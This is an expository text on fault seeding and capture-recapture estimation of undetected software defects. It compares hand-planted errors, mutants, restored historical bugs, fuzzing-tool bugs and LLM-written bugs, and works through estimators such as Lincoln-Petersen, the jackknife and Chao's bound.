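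Finding planted errors also takes effort that could have gone into finding real ones. Lloyd and colleagues compared testing with and without planted faults, keeping the total number of detections equal. When testers corrected each fault as they found it and detected about 70 percent of the faults, the extra precision from seeding roughly made up for the effort of finding the planted ones. With less thorough testing, a small amount of seeding improved precision a great deal. The comparison assumes that every detection takes the same effort.

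Errors can also affect one another in the code. A planted error that crashes a program at start-up hides every defect that would have appeared later in the test. Two errors can cancel out, as when a real defect makes a count one too high and a planted error makes it one too low. A planted error can also expose a real defect, by sending the program down a path it rarely takes or by making a reader reread the line above. The 1977 report lists being hidden by other errors as one reason some errors are harder to find than others, but does not measure the effect.

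Crashes affect people who read code less than people who run it, but a reader who finds an obvious planted error may rewrite the whole function and remove a real defect without listing it. Putting only one planted error in each copy of a program prevents planted errors from interfering with one another, though not with real defects. This approach is practical for automated tests but hardly for human reviewers, who would have to reread the same code for each planted error.

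### Planted errors left in the product

Planted errors that nobody removes become defects in the finished product. Cameron quotes a warning about this "obvious risk" from SWEBOK, a guide to accepted knowledge in software engineering. McConnell says two common problems in seeding programmes are that people forget to remove planted errors and that they introduce new errors while removing them, but he gives no figures for either.

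His remedy is to plant errors only by adding one or two lines of code, so that deleting those lines restores the original. This makes removal safe but limits which errors a team can plant. Many real defects are omissions, such as a missing check that a file exists, and the obvious way to imitate them is to take code out. If omissions are harder to notice than wrong lines, the rule makes the planted errors too easy to find.

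McConnell also advises removing all planted errors before the final system test, so a team cannot use them to measure that test. The team can avoid this conflict by planting the errors in a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, provided that someone applies the fixes for real defects to the product. A copy is easy to arrange for a review, because reviewers only read the code and list what they find.

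### The circularity objection

Many difficulties have kept fault seeding from wide use, and *Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* calls the need for representative faults the key issue. Pfleeger explains that this need is hard to meet because nobody knows a program's typical faults before finding them. To plant errors as hard to find as the unknown defects, a team would seem to need the same information it hopes to get by planting them.

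The argument proves less than it appears to, because the team needs to know how hard the defects are to find on average, not how many there are or where they are. It could learn this from other programs, and Pfleeger suggests basing the planted faults on records from similar past projects. She adds that this helps only if the team has built similar systems before, and that systems that seem similar may differ in unexpected ways. She avoids the problem by using capture-recapture with two test groups.

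Past records have another weakness, which is that reviews mostly record the defects that are easy to find. Suppose a past project had 50 easy defects, which reviewers find 80 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they find 10 percent of the time. The review found 40 easy defects and 5 hard ones. If a new program has 100 real defects in the same mix, the estimate depends on which past defects the team copies:

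| Past defects copied | Easy | Hard | Average chance of finding the copies | Estimate (true total 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the review | 40 | 5 | 72% | 62 |
| Missed by the review | 10 | 45 | 23% | 198 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 45% | 100 |

The planted errors should therefore include copies of defects that escaped earlier reviews and were found only in testing or use. *Persistent Software Errors* treats errors that escape normal review and debugging separately because they can be far more expensive than others. Such errors show what reviewers overlook, but a team that planted only copies of them would overestimate the defects in code that nobody has reviewed yet. For a first review, the team should copy the defects that earlier reviews caught and those they missed in the proportions in which they occurred.

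For a second review by similar people, escaped defects alone are the better model for planted errors, because the first review has already removed many of the defects that are easy to find. Using them partly answers Isoda's objection to seeding late in testing, because past escapes are examples of the errors that earlier tests miss. But a team may not have many, and if it has changed its tests or reviewers, it can't be sure that the same kinds still escape.

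Records of escaped defects are also incomplete. Suppose that later testing and use of the past project revealed 9 of the 10 easy defects that its review had missed, but only 15 of the 45 hard ones. The full record contains 49 easy defects and 20 hard ones. Copies of these have an average detection probability of 60 percent, which gives an estimate of 75. That is closer to the true number than the 62 from review records alone, but still too low, because 30 hard defects were never found and so could not be copied.

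## How planted errors are made and how closely they match real ones

People can plant errors taken from a project's own past defects, write new ones by hand, generate them with fixed rules, inject them with tools from security research, or ask a language model to write them. Every source leaves out some kinds of defect, especially missing requirements and design mistakes. A requirement is missing if users need something that nobody told the programmers to build, such as a way to refund a cancelled order. In a design mistake, each part works as its author intended, but the parts do the wrong thing together. For example, if two parts of a payment program both retry a failed payment, a customer may pay twice.

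Nearly all the studies that compare planted errors with real defects measure how often tests detect them, without anyone reading the code. The results therefore show how hard an error is to trigger, which can be quite different from how hard it is for a reviewer to spot.

### Knight and Ammann's test of the assumptions

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (1985), Knight and Ammann started with 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job. From these they made 408 versions, an average of 24 per program, each with one planted error.

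They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before it fails. A program that receives random inputs will fail after about ten of them if an error affects one input in ten, and after about 10,000 if it affects one in 10,000.

A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives results for three assumptions, one of which was that planted errors and real defects are about equally hard to find. Knight and Ammann considered this assumption supported because errors of both kinds could be arbitrarily hard to find. But the estimate depends on how hard each kind is to find on average, and the averages can differ even when the range of difficulty is the same.

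In the experiment, some planted errors were harder to find than others, and the same was true of real defects. The urn model assumes equal difficulty within each group, so its confidence intervals are only approximate, even when the two groups are equally hard to find on average.

The assumption that errors don't interfere with one another also failed, because a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. A tester then finds neither. The team counts the planted error as missed, which lowers the catch rate and raises the estimate of real defects, and the real defect returns when someone removes the planted error.

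Knight and Ammann concluded that seeding could still be useful if its model accounted for these results. But all 17 programs solved the same problem, so the experiment can't show how far the results apply to other kinds of software.

### Hand-planted errors and mutants

In principle a person can plant almost any defect. To imitate a missing requirement, they can delete a sentence from the requirements document, delete the code for it, and give the reviewer the edited document and code. But this works only for requirements that somebody thought of, and the most serious omissions may be requirements that nobody thought of. Writing errors by hand is also slow, and other researchers can't repeat the process exactly.

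Mutation avoids these two practical problems. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made by a fixed rule, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A tool can produce thousands of them. Deleting a statement can imitate a small omission, but no such rule can imitate the omission of a whole refund feature, or an error that makes two parts of a program retry the same payment.

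Some mutants contain no error. In a loop that counts in whole numbers, for example, replacing "less than 10" with "at most 9" doesn't change what the program does. If the team counts such a change as a planted error, a reviewer who correctly passes over it is recorded as missing an error, and the catch rate comes out too low.

Researchers disagree about whether planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, held that they are easier. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that errors planted by hand were harder to find than real ones, but that mutants were similar to real defects.

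The researchers used eight programs. Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, had 38 known real defects. The other seven, none longer than 513 lines, contained about 130 errors that ten people had planted by hand and tried to make as realistic as possible. The researchers also generated mutants of each program by changing whole-number constants, swapping operators, reversing conditions and deleting statements. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests per program and recorded what each set caught.

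On average, the tests caught 77 percent of the real defects in Space and 75 percent of its mutants. In the small programs, they caught 90 to 99 percent of the mutants but only 63 to 93 percent of the hand-planted errors.

With Space's mutants as the planted errors, the seeding formula would have estimated about 39 real defects in the program, close to the actual 38. Estimates from hand-planted errors could have been much less accurate. In the program Replace, the tests caught 93 percent of the mutants but only 67 percent of the hand-planted errors. If Replace had contained 100 real defects as easy to catch as its mutants, the tests would have missed 7 of them, but the formula would have estimated 46 missed defects from the hand-planted errors.

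The averages for Space also leave out how much the sets of tests differed. Individual sets caught between 53 and 97 percent of the real defects, but between 65 and 82 percent of the mutants. Some of the wider spread for real defects is due to chance, since there were only 38 of them and more than a thousand mutants. Still, a team has only one set of tests, and its catch rates for real defects and mutants may differ noticeably.

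Space was the only program with real defects, so comparing real errors with hand-planted ones also meant comparing a large program with seven small ones. On average, a real defect in Space made 14 percent of the available tests fail, compared with 3.5 percent for a hand-planted error in the small programs. Andrews and colleagues checked whether better tests in Space explained the difference. Better tests would also have caught more of the mutants in Space, but those were harder to detect than the mutants in most of the small programs.

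The hand-planted errors were hard to detect partly because the researchers who first prepared the seven programs had screened them. The researchers discarded about 38 percent of the suggested errors as too easy, because at least 350 tests detected them, and 18 percent as too hard. Musa's claim could therefore still be right, since people may well tend to plant easy errors if nobody removes them afterwards.

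### Defects restored from a project's history

Programmers usually keep every version of a program, with notes on what each change was for. They can use these records to find the change that fixed an old defect, then undo that change. This restores a defect that a programmer really made, in a known place.

Many defects are lost on the way. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, began with 1,179 changes that the developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes:

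| Step | Changes left |
|---|---|
| Marked as a bug fix | 1,179 |
| Both versions compile | 836 |
| A test reproduces the defect | 437 |
| The fix can be separated from other changes | 357 |

The remaining 30 percent were defects that somebody had noticed and fixed, that a test could demonstrate, and whose fix could be separated from other work. A missing refund feature would probably appear in the records as a feature request. Developers may fix a design mistake by rewriting much of the program, which nobody can reverse in a few lines. In an actual review, a reviewer who has worked on the project may also remember the old fix.

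Records of real defects can guide planting even if nobody restores those defects. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, used field data from an IBM operating system to decide what to inject. To avoid a long wait for failures, they injected not the defects but the errors that defects cause when a program runs. This suits experiments on how a system handles errors, but it gives reviewers no faulty code to find.

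Just and colleagues also compared their restored defects with about 230,000 mutants. For each defect, they prepared sets of tests that differed only by the one test that revealed the defect, to see whether that test also caught mutants that the other tests missed. It did for 73 percent of the defects. Another 10 percent would need new or stronger mutation rules to produce such mutants, and for the remaining 17 percent, better rules would not produce them.

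Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real defects, even when they ran the same amount of code. This makes mutants useful for comparing sets of tests, but estimating missed defects also requires that the tests catch about the same share of mutants as of real defects. If three sets of tests catch 90, 60 and 30 percent of the mutants but 45, 30 and 15 percent of the real defects, the correlation is perfect, yet dividing the number of real defects found by the share of mutants caught gives half the true total in each case.

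### Looking alike and behaving alike

Several tools try to make planted errors realistic by imitating the text of real defects. In *Syntactic Vs. Semantic similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (2021), Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues found no link between how similar errors look and how similarly they behave.

They measured resemblance in the text with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words or symbols and equals 1 for identical texts. For behaviour, they compared the tests that fail:

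similarity = tests that fail for both / √(tests that fail for one × tests that fail for the other)

If a real defect makes 4 tests fail and a planted error makes 9 fail, with 3 in common, their similarity is 3 / √(4 × 9) = 0.5. The similarity is 1 only if both make exactly the same tests fail.

In one example, a function removes an item from a list and returns what the item contained. The correct version first checks that there is an item, but the real defect lacks this check. A mutation rule keeps the line but replaces its condition with "true", so the program always goes ahead as if there were an item. The mutant has a BLEU score of only 0.48 against the real defect, but the two behave identically.

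Ojdanic and colleagues then counted how many real defects in a standard collection had a planted counterpart with similar behaviour:

| Tool | How it makes errors | Real defects with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Replaces parts of the code with what a language model predicts | 60% |
| PiTest | Applies ordinary mutation rules | 47% |
| IBIR | Reverses common repairs | 43% |
| DeepMutation | Imitates changes learned from past bug fixes | 7% |

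PiTest applied more than 120 rules wherever they fitted, while DeepMutation made one change per function. This difference may account for much of the gap between their results. IBIR needs a written report of a defect to imitate it, so it can't imitate defects that nobody has noticed.

Finding a counterpart for 60 percent of the defects is also not evidence that the planted errors are representative. A tool that makes hundreds of changes may produce one that behaves like the real defect, even if the average change is much easier or harder to detect. A team that plants 20 of the changes at random gets a set that is about as hard to detect as the average change.

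Mutants and real defects can also differ in how often their effects reach the final result. Sometimes a defect produces a wrong value partway through a calculation, but a later step discards it, so the final result is still right. According to *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), this almost never happened with real defects when the tests ran small pieces of a program separately, but it was much more common with mutants. It happened with real defects considerably more often when the tests ran whole programs. A test that checks only the final result will miss such an error, but someone reading the code can still see the wrong line.

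### Bugs injected by security tools

Security researchers plant bugs to evaluate fuzzers, which look for crashes by running software on huge numbers of unusual inputs. LAVA, a tool introduced in 2016, plants bugs automatically in C programs. It runs the program and follows the input through it, looking for bytes that reach a certain point without affecting what the program does. It then adds code that saves these bytes and damages the program's memory if they equal a chosen number. Finally, it checks that an input with this number triggers the bug and that normal inputs don't cause a crash.

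The method records precisely where each bug is and how to trigger it. But it produces only a few forms of memory error. It can't plant a wrong price calculation that runs without crashing, let alone a missing requirement.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, most of them from LAVA, using more than 80 years of processor time. In SQLite, a database, and tcpdump, a tool for analysing network traffic, the fuzzers found 83 of the 132 planted bugs but none of the 46 real bugs that people had already reported. With these counts, the seeding formula would have given an estimate of zero real defects (0 × 132/83).

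A likely reason is that the planted bugs were in places fuzzers easily reach. LAVA can confirm that a bug works only if it lies on a path the program took in the trial run, so the planted bugs cluster on the program's main path, while real bugs mostly lie elsewhere. Planting bugs further from that path avoids this clustering, but then nobody can be sure that any input triggers them. The fuzzers found only one of 97 such bugs in one image decoder, and some of the other 96 may be impossible to trigger.

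Later versions of LAVA made the triggers more complicated, for example by requiring three values from the input to satisfy an equation. Bundt and colleagues found that these changes made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than real ones. The real bugs were a difficult set, probably because developers had removed many of the easier ones before release. The gap might therefore be smaller in new code.

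### Errors written by language models

A language model can write an error that fits the surrounding code, without relying on a fixed list of changes. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, gives a model a test command and tells it to change the program so that the command fails. The change must be small, realistic and in the project's style. The model may run the command at most three times and must revise its change if the command still passes.

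These instructions rule out some defects. The model may not alter tests, configuration or public interfaces (the parts of a program that other programs rely on), so it can't plant mistakes there. It can't plant a missing requirement either, because a test can catch a defect only if somebody already knew what the program should do.

Asking a model for a realistic bug doesn't ensure that the bug is realistic. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compares bugs that an AI agent using Claude Sonnet 4 planted in existing programs on purpose with bugs that it introduced by accident. For the deliberate bugs, the researchers told the agent to break something. For the accidental ones, they told it to add a new feature without breaking existing ones, and they recorded a bug whenever an existing test failed. If all the tests still passed, they had the agent continue until one failed, so some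 of these bugs weren't entirely accidental.

Most of the deliberate bugs were either inconsistencies in stored information or unintended changes to data that other parts of the program were using. The accidental bugs were spread across bug types in roughly the same way as real ones, according to a classification made with the help of a language model.

Sonwane and colleagues then had three AI models try to repair the bugs. The table shows the share that each one repaired. The first column of bugs comes from real changes that researchers reversed, and the second comes from mutation rules and from rewriting by a language model:

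| Model making the repair | Reversed real changes | Rules and rewriting | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

The accidental bugs were clearly the hardest for two of the three models. *BugPilot* describes them as the hardest for all three, but GPT-4o repaired more of them than of the deliberate ones. Being the hardest does not make the accidental bugs the best match for real bugs. GPT-5 repaired 67.8 percent of the deliberate bugs, close to its 68.7 percent for reversed real changes, but only 53.4 percent of the accidental ones.

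Size may explain part of the difficulty. An accidental bug came with a whole new feature, which on average changed four files and added 416 lines. A deliberate bug changed one or two files and added 12 lines. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs, the figures are one or two files and about 6 lines. The deliberate bugs are therefore closer to real ones in size, although the accidental bugs are closer in type.

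Repairing a bug is also a different task from finding one. The models in this experiment received a description of what was going wrong, whereas a reviewer gets only the code and doesn't know whether it contains a bug. A bug may be obvious from the description but hard to notice without it, or easy to notice but hard to repair.

Accidental bugs are also harder to use as seeds because seeding needs a record of every planted error. When a test fails, someone still has to find the mistake among hundreds of new lines, which may contain other mistakes that no test caught. If a reviewer reports one of these, the team has to decide whether it is a false alarm, a real defect or part of the planted error.

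Researchers can also train a model to plant bugs of a chosen difficulty. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent plants bugs and another tries to repair them. The planting agent's reward depends partly on how often the repairs succeed, with a penalty for bugs that are extremely easy or extremely hard. The system also turns failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes developers make in ordinary work.

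A team could use similar feedback to adjust planted errors to any catch rate, but the circularity objection applies to the choice of rate. Penalising bugs that are almost never repaired would also remove the hardest ones, and an estimate of missed defects depends heavily on those.

### Detection by tests and by readers

The errors that are hard to find with the tests in these experiments may not be the ones that reviewers find hard to spot. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" adds a single character in most programming languages, and a reader can easily miss it, but one test at the boundary will expose it. If a program doesn't close a file after a rare network failure, few tests will cause that failure, but an experienced reader may see at once that the line to close the file is missing.

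Planted errors can also look artificial. In the example from Ojdanic and colleagues, the mutant and the real defect made the same tests fail, but a reader would be more likely to notice the mutant, a condition consisting only of the word "true", than the real defect, a missing check. Many of the bugs that LAVA plants use functions called "lava_set" and "lava_get", which a reviewer could find with a text search. Similarity in the text may therefore matter a good deal in a review, even though it made no difference to the tests.

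Other defects have no effect on tests. A comment may describe the opposite of what the code does, or a document may give the wrong limit for a setting. Reviewers can find these defects, but a study that measures mean time to failure or counts failed tests can't include them.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared code reading with two kinds of testing. To find out whether planted errors suit a review, an experiment would also have to compare how well the same reviewers catch planted and real defects. Real defects restored from a project's history make this possible because their locations are known. Experimenters would put restored defects and mutants into the same code and count how many of each the reviewers catch.

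Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 restored defects and 18 of 40 mutants. The catch rates are 30 and 45 percent, so the team should multiply an estimate based on mutants by 1.5. This correction is uncertain because the numbers are small. If each find is independent of the others, a 95 percent interval for the restored-defect catch rate divided by the mutant catch rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. The interval includes 1, so mutants may be no easier to find than restored defects. With 400 of each and the same catch rates, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.8.

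Even a precise ratio would compare mutants only with defects that somebody had already found, so the bias from incomplete records would remain.

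## How overlap between reviewers gives an estimate

Capture-recapture avoids the problem of making realistic errors, because each reviewer's finds take the place of planted errors for measuring the other.

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the estimate for two proofreaders who read the same proofs independently. One notices *A* misprints, the other notices *B*, and *C* misprints are on both lists. The total is then about *A* × *B* / *C*, which is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Subtracting the *A* + *B* − *C* different misprints on the two lists leaves

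misprints that both missed = (*A* − *C*) × (*B* − *C*) / *C*

Suppose some code contains 50 defects, and each of two reviewers has a 40 percent chance of finding any one of them. On average, each finds 20 defects and 8 are on both lists. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, arrange such counts in a table with one empty cell:

| | Reviewer 2 found | Reviewer 2 missed |
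|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 found | 8 | 12 |
| Reviewer 1 missed | 12 | ? |

Reviewer 2 found 8 of the defects that reviewer 1 found and missed 12, which is three missed for every two found. If the reviewers work independently, the same ratio holds among the defects that reviewer 1 missed. Reviewer 2 found 12 of those, and so probably missed 18. Polya's formula gives the same number, 12 × 12 / 8 = 18. Adding these 18 to the 32 defects on the reviewers' lists gives 50, which is the true total.

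This derivation treats the actual counts as if they were averages. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) notes that no rigorous theorem had justified that step and supplies one. The approximation can be poor when the lists are short, as it was for the two debuggers in the 1977 report.

According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, many readers wrote in about Polya's note. One pointed out that Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. Another observed that the formula gives no answer if the two lists have nothing in common. A correction by Chapman, which El Emam and Laitenberger recommend for two reviewers, fixes this. Like the corrected formula for seeding, it adds one to the divisor, so the example gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 missed defects. If the two lists of 20 had nothing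 in common, it would give 400. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but lists with no overlap provide no evidence of a thorough review.

### Versions, duplicates and false reports

Both reviewers have to read the same version, because their lists can't overlap if the author corrects the first reviewer's 20 finds before the second starts. A team can still estimate the total in that case if the reviewers are equally good. If each catches 40 percent of the defects present, the second finds 12 of the remaining 30. The team sees that the number of finds has dropped by 40 percent, from 20 to 12, so it infers a catch rate of 40 percent and an original total of 20 / 0.4 = 50. But the second list might also be shorter because the second reviewer was less careful.

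Someone also has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same defect. In the requirements documents that Briand and colleagues studied, one defect could show up in several places, and inspectors could describe it differently. Two people therefore went through the lists to merge duplicates. The researchers knew every defect in advance, so they did not have to worry about false reports. An ordinary team does, and mistakes of either kind can change the estimate a lot:

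| Mistake in the example | List 1 | List 2 | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| Two shared defects counted as different ones | 20 | 20 | 6 | 67 |
| Two pairs of different defects counted as shared | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Five false reports on each list, all different | 25 | 25 | 8 | 78 |
| The same five false reports on both lists | 25 | 25 | 13 | 48 |

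False reports that only one reviewer makes are especially harmful because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Checking every report before calculating the estimate avoids this error.

If nobody can match the reports, the lengths of the lists alone can still give an estimate, provided the reviewers have examined many separate items. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, use the fact that an item with many defects tends to produce two long lists. The more of the defects two inspectors catch, the more closely their counts rise and fall together. The estimated average number of defects per item is the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance, a measure of how much the counts vary together. In simulations with 100 items, an average of 10 defects per item and inspectors who caught 40 and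 70 percent of them, the estimates averaged 10.5 and typically varied by about 2.5 either way.

The method assumes that defects are spread randomly over the items, so that the variance of the number of defects per item equals the average. Source files differ greatly in length and complexity, and some have far more defects than others. If the variance is twice the average, the estimate is half the true number.

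### When some defects are easier to find

Even with perfect matching, unequal difficulty makes the estimate too low. Suppose again that there are 50 defects, but that each reviewer has a 70 percent chance of finding any of the 25 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 25 hard ones. Each reviewer still finds 20 on average, 17.5 easy and 2.5 hard, but the average overlap rises from 8 defects to 12.5, almost all of them easy.

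The estimate is 20 × 20 / 12.5 = 32 defects. Together the reviewers found 27.5 different defects, so the estimate implies that they missed 4.5. They actually missed 22.5, about 20 of them hard.

When errors are planted, variation in difficulty does no harm as long as their average difficulty matches that of the real defects. Variation does bias an estimate based on overlap, because the defects reviewer 1 finds are easier than average. Reviewer 2 catches on average 12.5 of reviewer 1's 20 finds, or 62.5 percent, but only 40 percent of all defects. The estimated total is therefore too low, as it would be if planted errors were too easy to find.

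A general rule gives the size of the error. If the reviewers were independent, they would share *A* × *B* / *N* defects on average, where *N* is the true total. If the actual overlap is larger by a factor of 1 + *g*, the estimate is about

*N* / (1 + *g*)

In the example, 12.5 / 8 is 1.56, so *g* is 0.56 and the estimate is 50 / 1.56 = 32. When two equally good reviewers find the same defects hard to detect, *g* is the variance of the detection probabilities divided by the square of their average. Small differences between these probabilities therefore have little effect on the estimate. If the probabilities were 50 and 30 percent instead of 70 and 10, *g* would be only 0.06 and the estimate 47.

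The estimate of missed defects is too low by a larger factor than the estimate of the total. That factor is the odds ratio of the table of counts, which is the number of defects both reviewers found times the number both missed, divided by the product of the other two cells. The odds ratio equals 1 if the reviewers are independent. Here it is 12.5 × 22.5 / (7.5 × 7.5) = 5, so the estimate is 4.5 missed defects instead of 22.5.

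### When reviewers influence each other or specialise

The rule applies to any cause of extra overlap. In the example of the 50 equally difficult defects, suppose reviewer 2 reads reviewer 1's comments and confirms 6 of the 12 defects reported there that they would otherwise have missed. Reviewer 2's list grows to 26 defects, 14 of them shared, and the estimate drops from 50 to 20 × 26 / 14, or about 37. If reviewer 2 instead leaves out everything reviewer 1 has already reported, as people often do in ordinary code review, the overlap disappears. Reviewers therefore have to make their lists before they see each other's.

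Reviewers with different specialties share too few defects, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose 25 of the 50 defects concern security and the other 25 concern calculations. One reviewer finds 70 percent of the security defects and 10 percent of the calculation defects, and the second reviewer does the reverse. Each still finds 20 defects on average, but they share only 3.5. As a result, *g* is −0.56 and the estimate is 114.

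The specialists do the better review, because they find 36.5 different defects between them, compared with 27.5 for the two reviewers who both missed the hard ones. But their overlap gives an estimate of 78 missed defects, when they actually missed 13.5. A team that assigns people different tasks to find more defects should not use the overlap between them to estimate how many they missed. It could instead have two people do each task and make a separate estimate for each type of defect.

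Two lists can't show whether *g* is positive, negative or zero. They provide three counts (defects found by one reviewer, by the other, and by both), and the method uses all three to calculate the reviewers' two catch rates and the total, which leaves no data for checking the result. The counts in the example with easy and hard defects are exactly those expected from 32 equally difficult defects and two reviewers who each catch 62.5 percent of them.

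### Four models for several reviewers

More reviewers provide more information, because a team can see how many defects had one finder, two finders, and so on. Briand and colleagues describe four standard models, all from wildlife research. They differ in which detection probabilities may vary:

| Model | Reviewers may differ in ability | Defects may differ in difficulty | What the team must count |
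|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | Finds per reviewer, number of different defects |
| Mt | Yes | No | Finds per reviewer, number of different defects |
| Mh | No | Yes | Number of finders for each defect |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | Finds per reviewer and finders for each defect |

The *t* stands for time, since biologists catch more animals on some days than on others. Small mammals, for example, stay sheltered when it rains. A careless reviewer is like a rainy day, because they find fewer defects. The *h* stands for heterogeneity, which here means that some defects are harder to find than others. With two reviewers, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate belongs to Mt, so it allows for differences in the reviewers' ability but not in the defects' difficulty.

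Wildlife researchers also have models for animals that are more likely to enter baited traps after their first capture. These models depend on the order of the trapping days, and Briand and colleagues leave them out because inspectors who work separately have no natural order.

Mth allows for both kinds of difference, but it calculates the chance of detection by multiplying a number for the reviewer by a number for the defect. A reviewer who is twice as likely as another to find one defect is therefore twice as likely to find every other defect, so the model can't represent the security and calculation specialists. Briand and colleagues mention an extension of Mt by Ebrahimi that allows for reviewers who collaborate or specialise.

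The samples can be successive batches of bug reports instead of individual reviewers' findings. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the models this way to crowdtesting, in which many outside testers send in reports. In its example for the Mth model, six batches contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch, and the estimated total is 24.

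A model is only a set of assumptions about what may vary. To get an estimate from it, a team also needs an estimator, a formula or procedure based on the model, and one model can have several. The rest of this section applies some estimators to the same example, in which four reviewers find 20 different defects. Of these, 10 were found by only one reviewer, 5 by two, 3 by three, and 2 by all four.

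M0 is the simplest. The four lists contain 10 + 10 + 9 + 8 = 37 entries, or 9.25 per reviewer. If the code had 23 defects, the catch rate of each reviewer would be about 40 percent. All four would miss a given defect with a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, so they would miss about 3 of the 23 and find 20, as they did. The estimate is therefore about 23. (Maximum likelihood, restricted to whole numbers, gives 22.) Comparing the counts with those that the model predicts for 23 defects shows a problem:

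| Number of finders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by M0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Actual | unknown | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The number of defects found by exactly one reviewer is higher than predicted, as is the number found by four, while the number found by two is lower. Differences in difficulty produce this pattern, because every reviewer finds the obvious defects and only a lucky one finds a hard defect. With only 20 defects, chance could also produce it.

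### The jackknife

The most common estimator for Mh is the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton introduced in 1978. Its simplest version, called first-order, is

*D* + *f*₁ × (*k* − 1) / *k*

where *D* is the number of different defects found, *k* is the number of reviewers, and *f*₁ is the number of defects with exactly one finder. For the worked case, this is 20 + 10 × 3/4 = 27.5.

The formula comes from working out how many defects would have been found with one reviewer fewer. Leaving out a reviewer removes the defects that only that person found. Ten defects were found by only one of the four reviewers, so leaving out one reviewer removes 2.5 on average. Three reviewers would have found an average of 17.5 defects, and the fourth raised this to 20.

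The jackknife then assumes that the number of missed defects is proportional to 1 / *k*. For some number *c*, three reviewers would miss *c* / 3 and four would miss *c* / 4. The difference, *c* / 12, is the 2.5 defects that the fourth reviewer added. So *c* is 30, and four reviewers would miss 30 / 4 = 7.5 defects.

Missed defects in software reviews need not decline in this way. The first-order jackknife estimate is also always less than twice the number of defects found, although reviewers may well have missed more than half of the defects. For example, if four reviewers found 20 defects, the estimate would be only 35 even if every defect had just one finder.

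Higher-order versions of the jackknife also use the numbers of defects found by two, three or more reviewers. Burnham and Overton provided a statistical test for choosing the order. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, notes that the jackknife generally works well if many animals are caught fairly often, but usually underestimates the population if most are caught only once or twice.

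### Chao's lower bound

Chao proposed a different estimator for populations in which most animals are hard to catch:

*D* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

where *f*₂ is the number of defects with exactly two finders. The worked case gives 20 + 100 / 10 = 30.

This version assumes many samples and small detection probabilities. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give a form that also holds for a few reviewers with high detection probabilities. It multiplies the estimated number of missed defects by (*k* − 1) / *k*, which is 3/4 for four reviewers. This lowers the total estimate from 30 to 27.5, which matches the first-order jackknife estimate only because *f*₁ is exactly twice *f*₂. The adjusted Chao estimate is higher than the jackknife's when *f*₁ is more than twice *f*₂, and lower when it is less.

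To see where the formula comes from, suppose that every defect has the same detection probability *p*. The chances that none, one or two of *k* reviewers find it are

none: (1 − *p*)ᵏ

one: *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

two: *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻²

If the chance that exactly one reviewer finds a defect is squared and divided by twice the chance that exactly two do, the factors of *p* cancel. The result is the chance that no reviewer finds it, times *k* / (*k* − 1). Multiplying by (*k* − 1) / *k* therefore gives the expected number of missed defects exactly.

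If the defects differ in difficulty, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number missed is at least this large. This is because the formula treats the missed defects as if they were as hard to find as those with one or two finders, but on average they are harder. No formula can give a matching upper bound, because the reviewers' lists would be exactly the same if the code contained another 100 defects that none of them could notice.

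The bound can be far below the true number. Suppose four reviewers examine the code with 25 easy and 25 hard defects, with detection probabilities of 70 and 10 percent as before. On average, they find 33.4 defects and miss 16.6:

| Estimator | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 34.5 | 1 |
| Chao, adjusted for four reviewers | 37.4 | 4 |
| Chao, simple formula | 38.8 | 5 |
| First-order jackknife | 40.3 | 7 |
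| True number | 50 | 16.6 |

Allowing for differences in how hard defects are to find improves the estimates, but they are all still much too low. Most of the defects found by exactly two reviewers are easy ones, which make *f*₂ large and the Chao estimate small.

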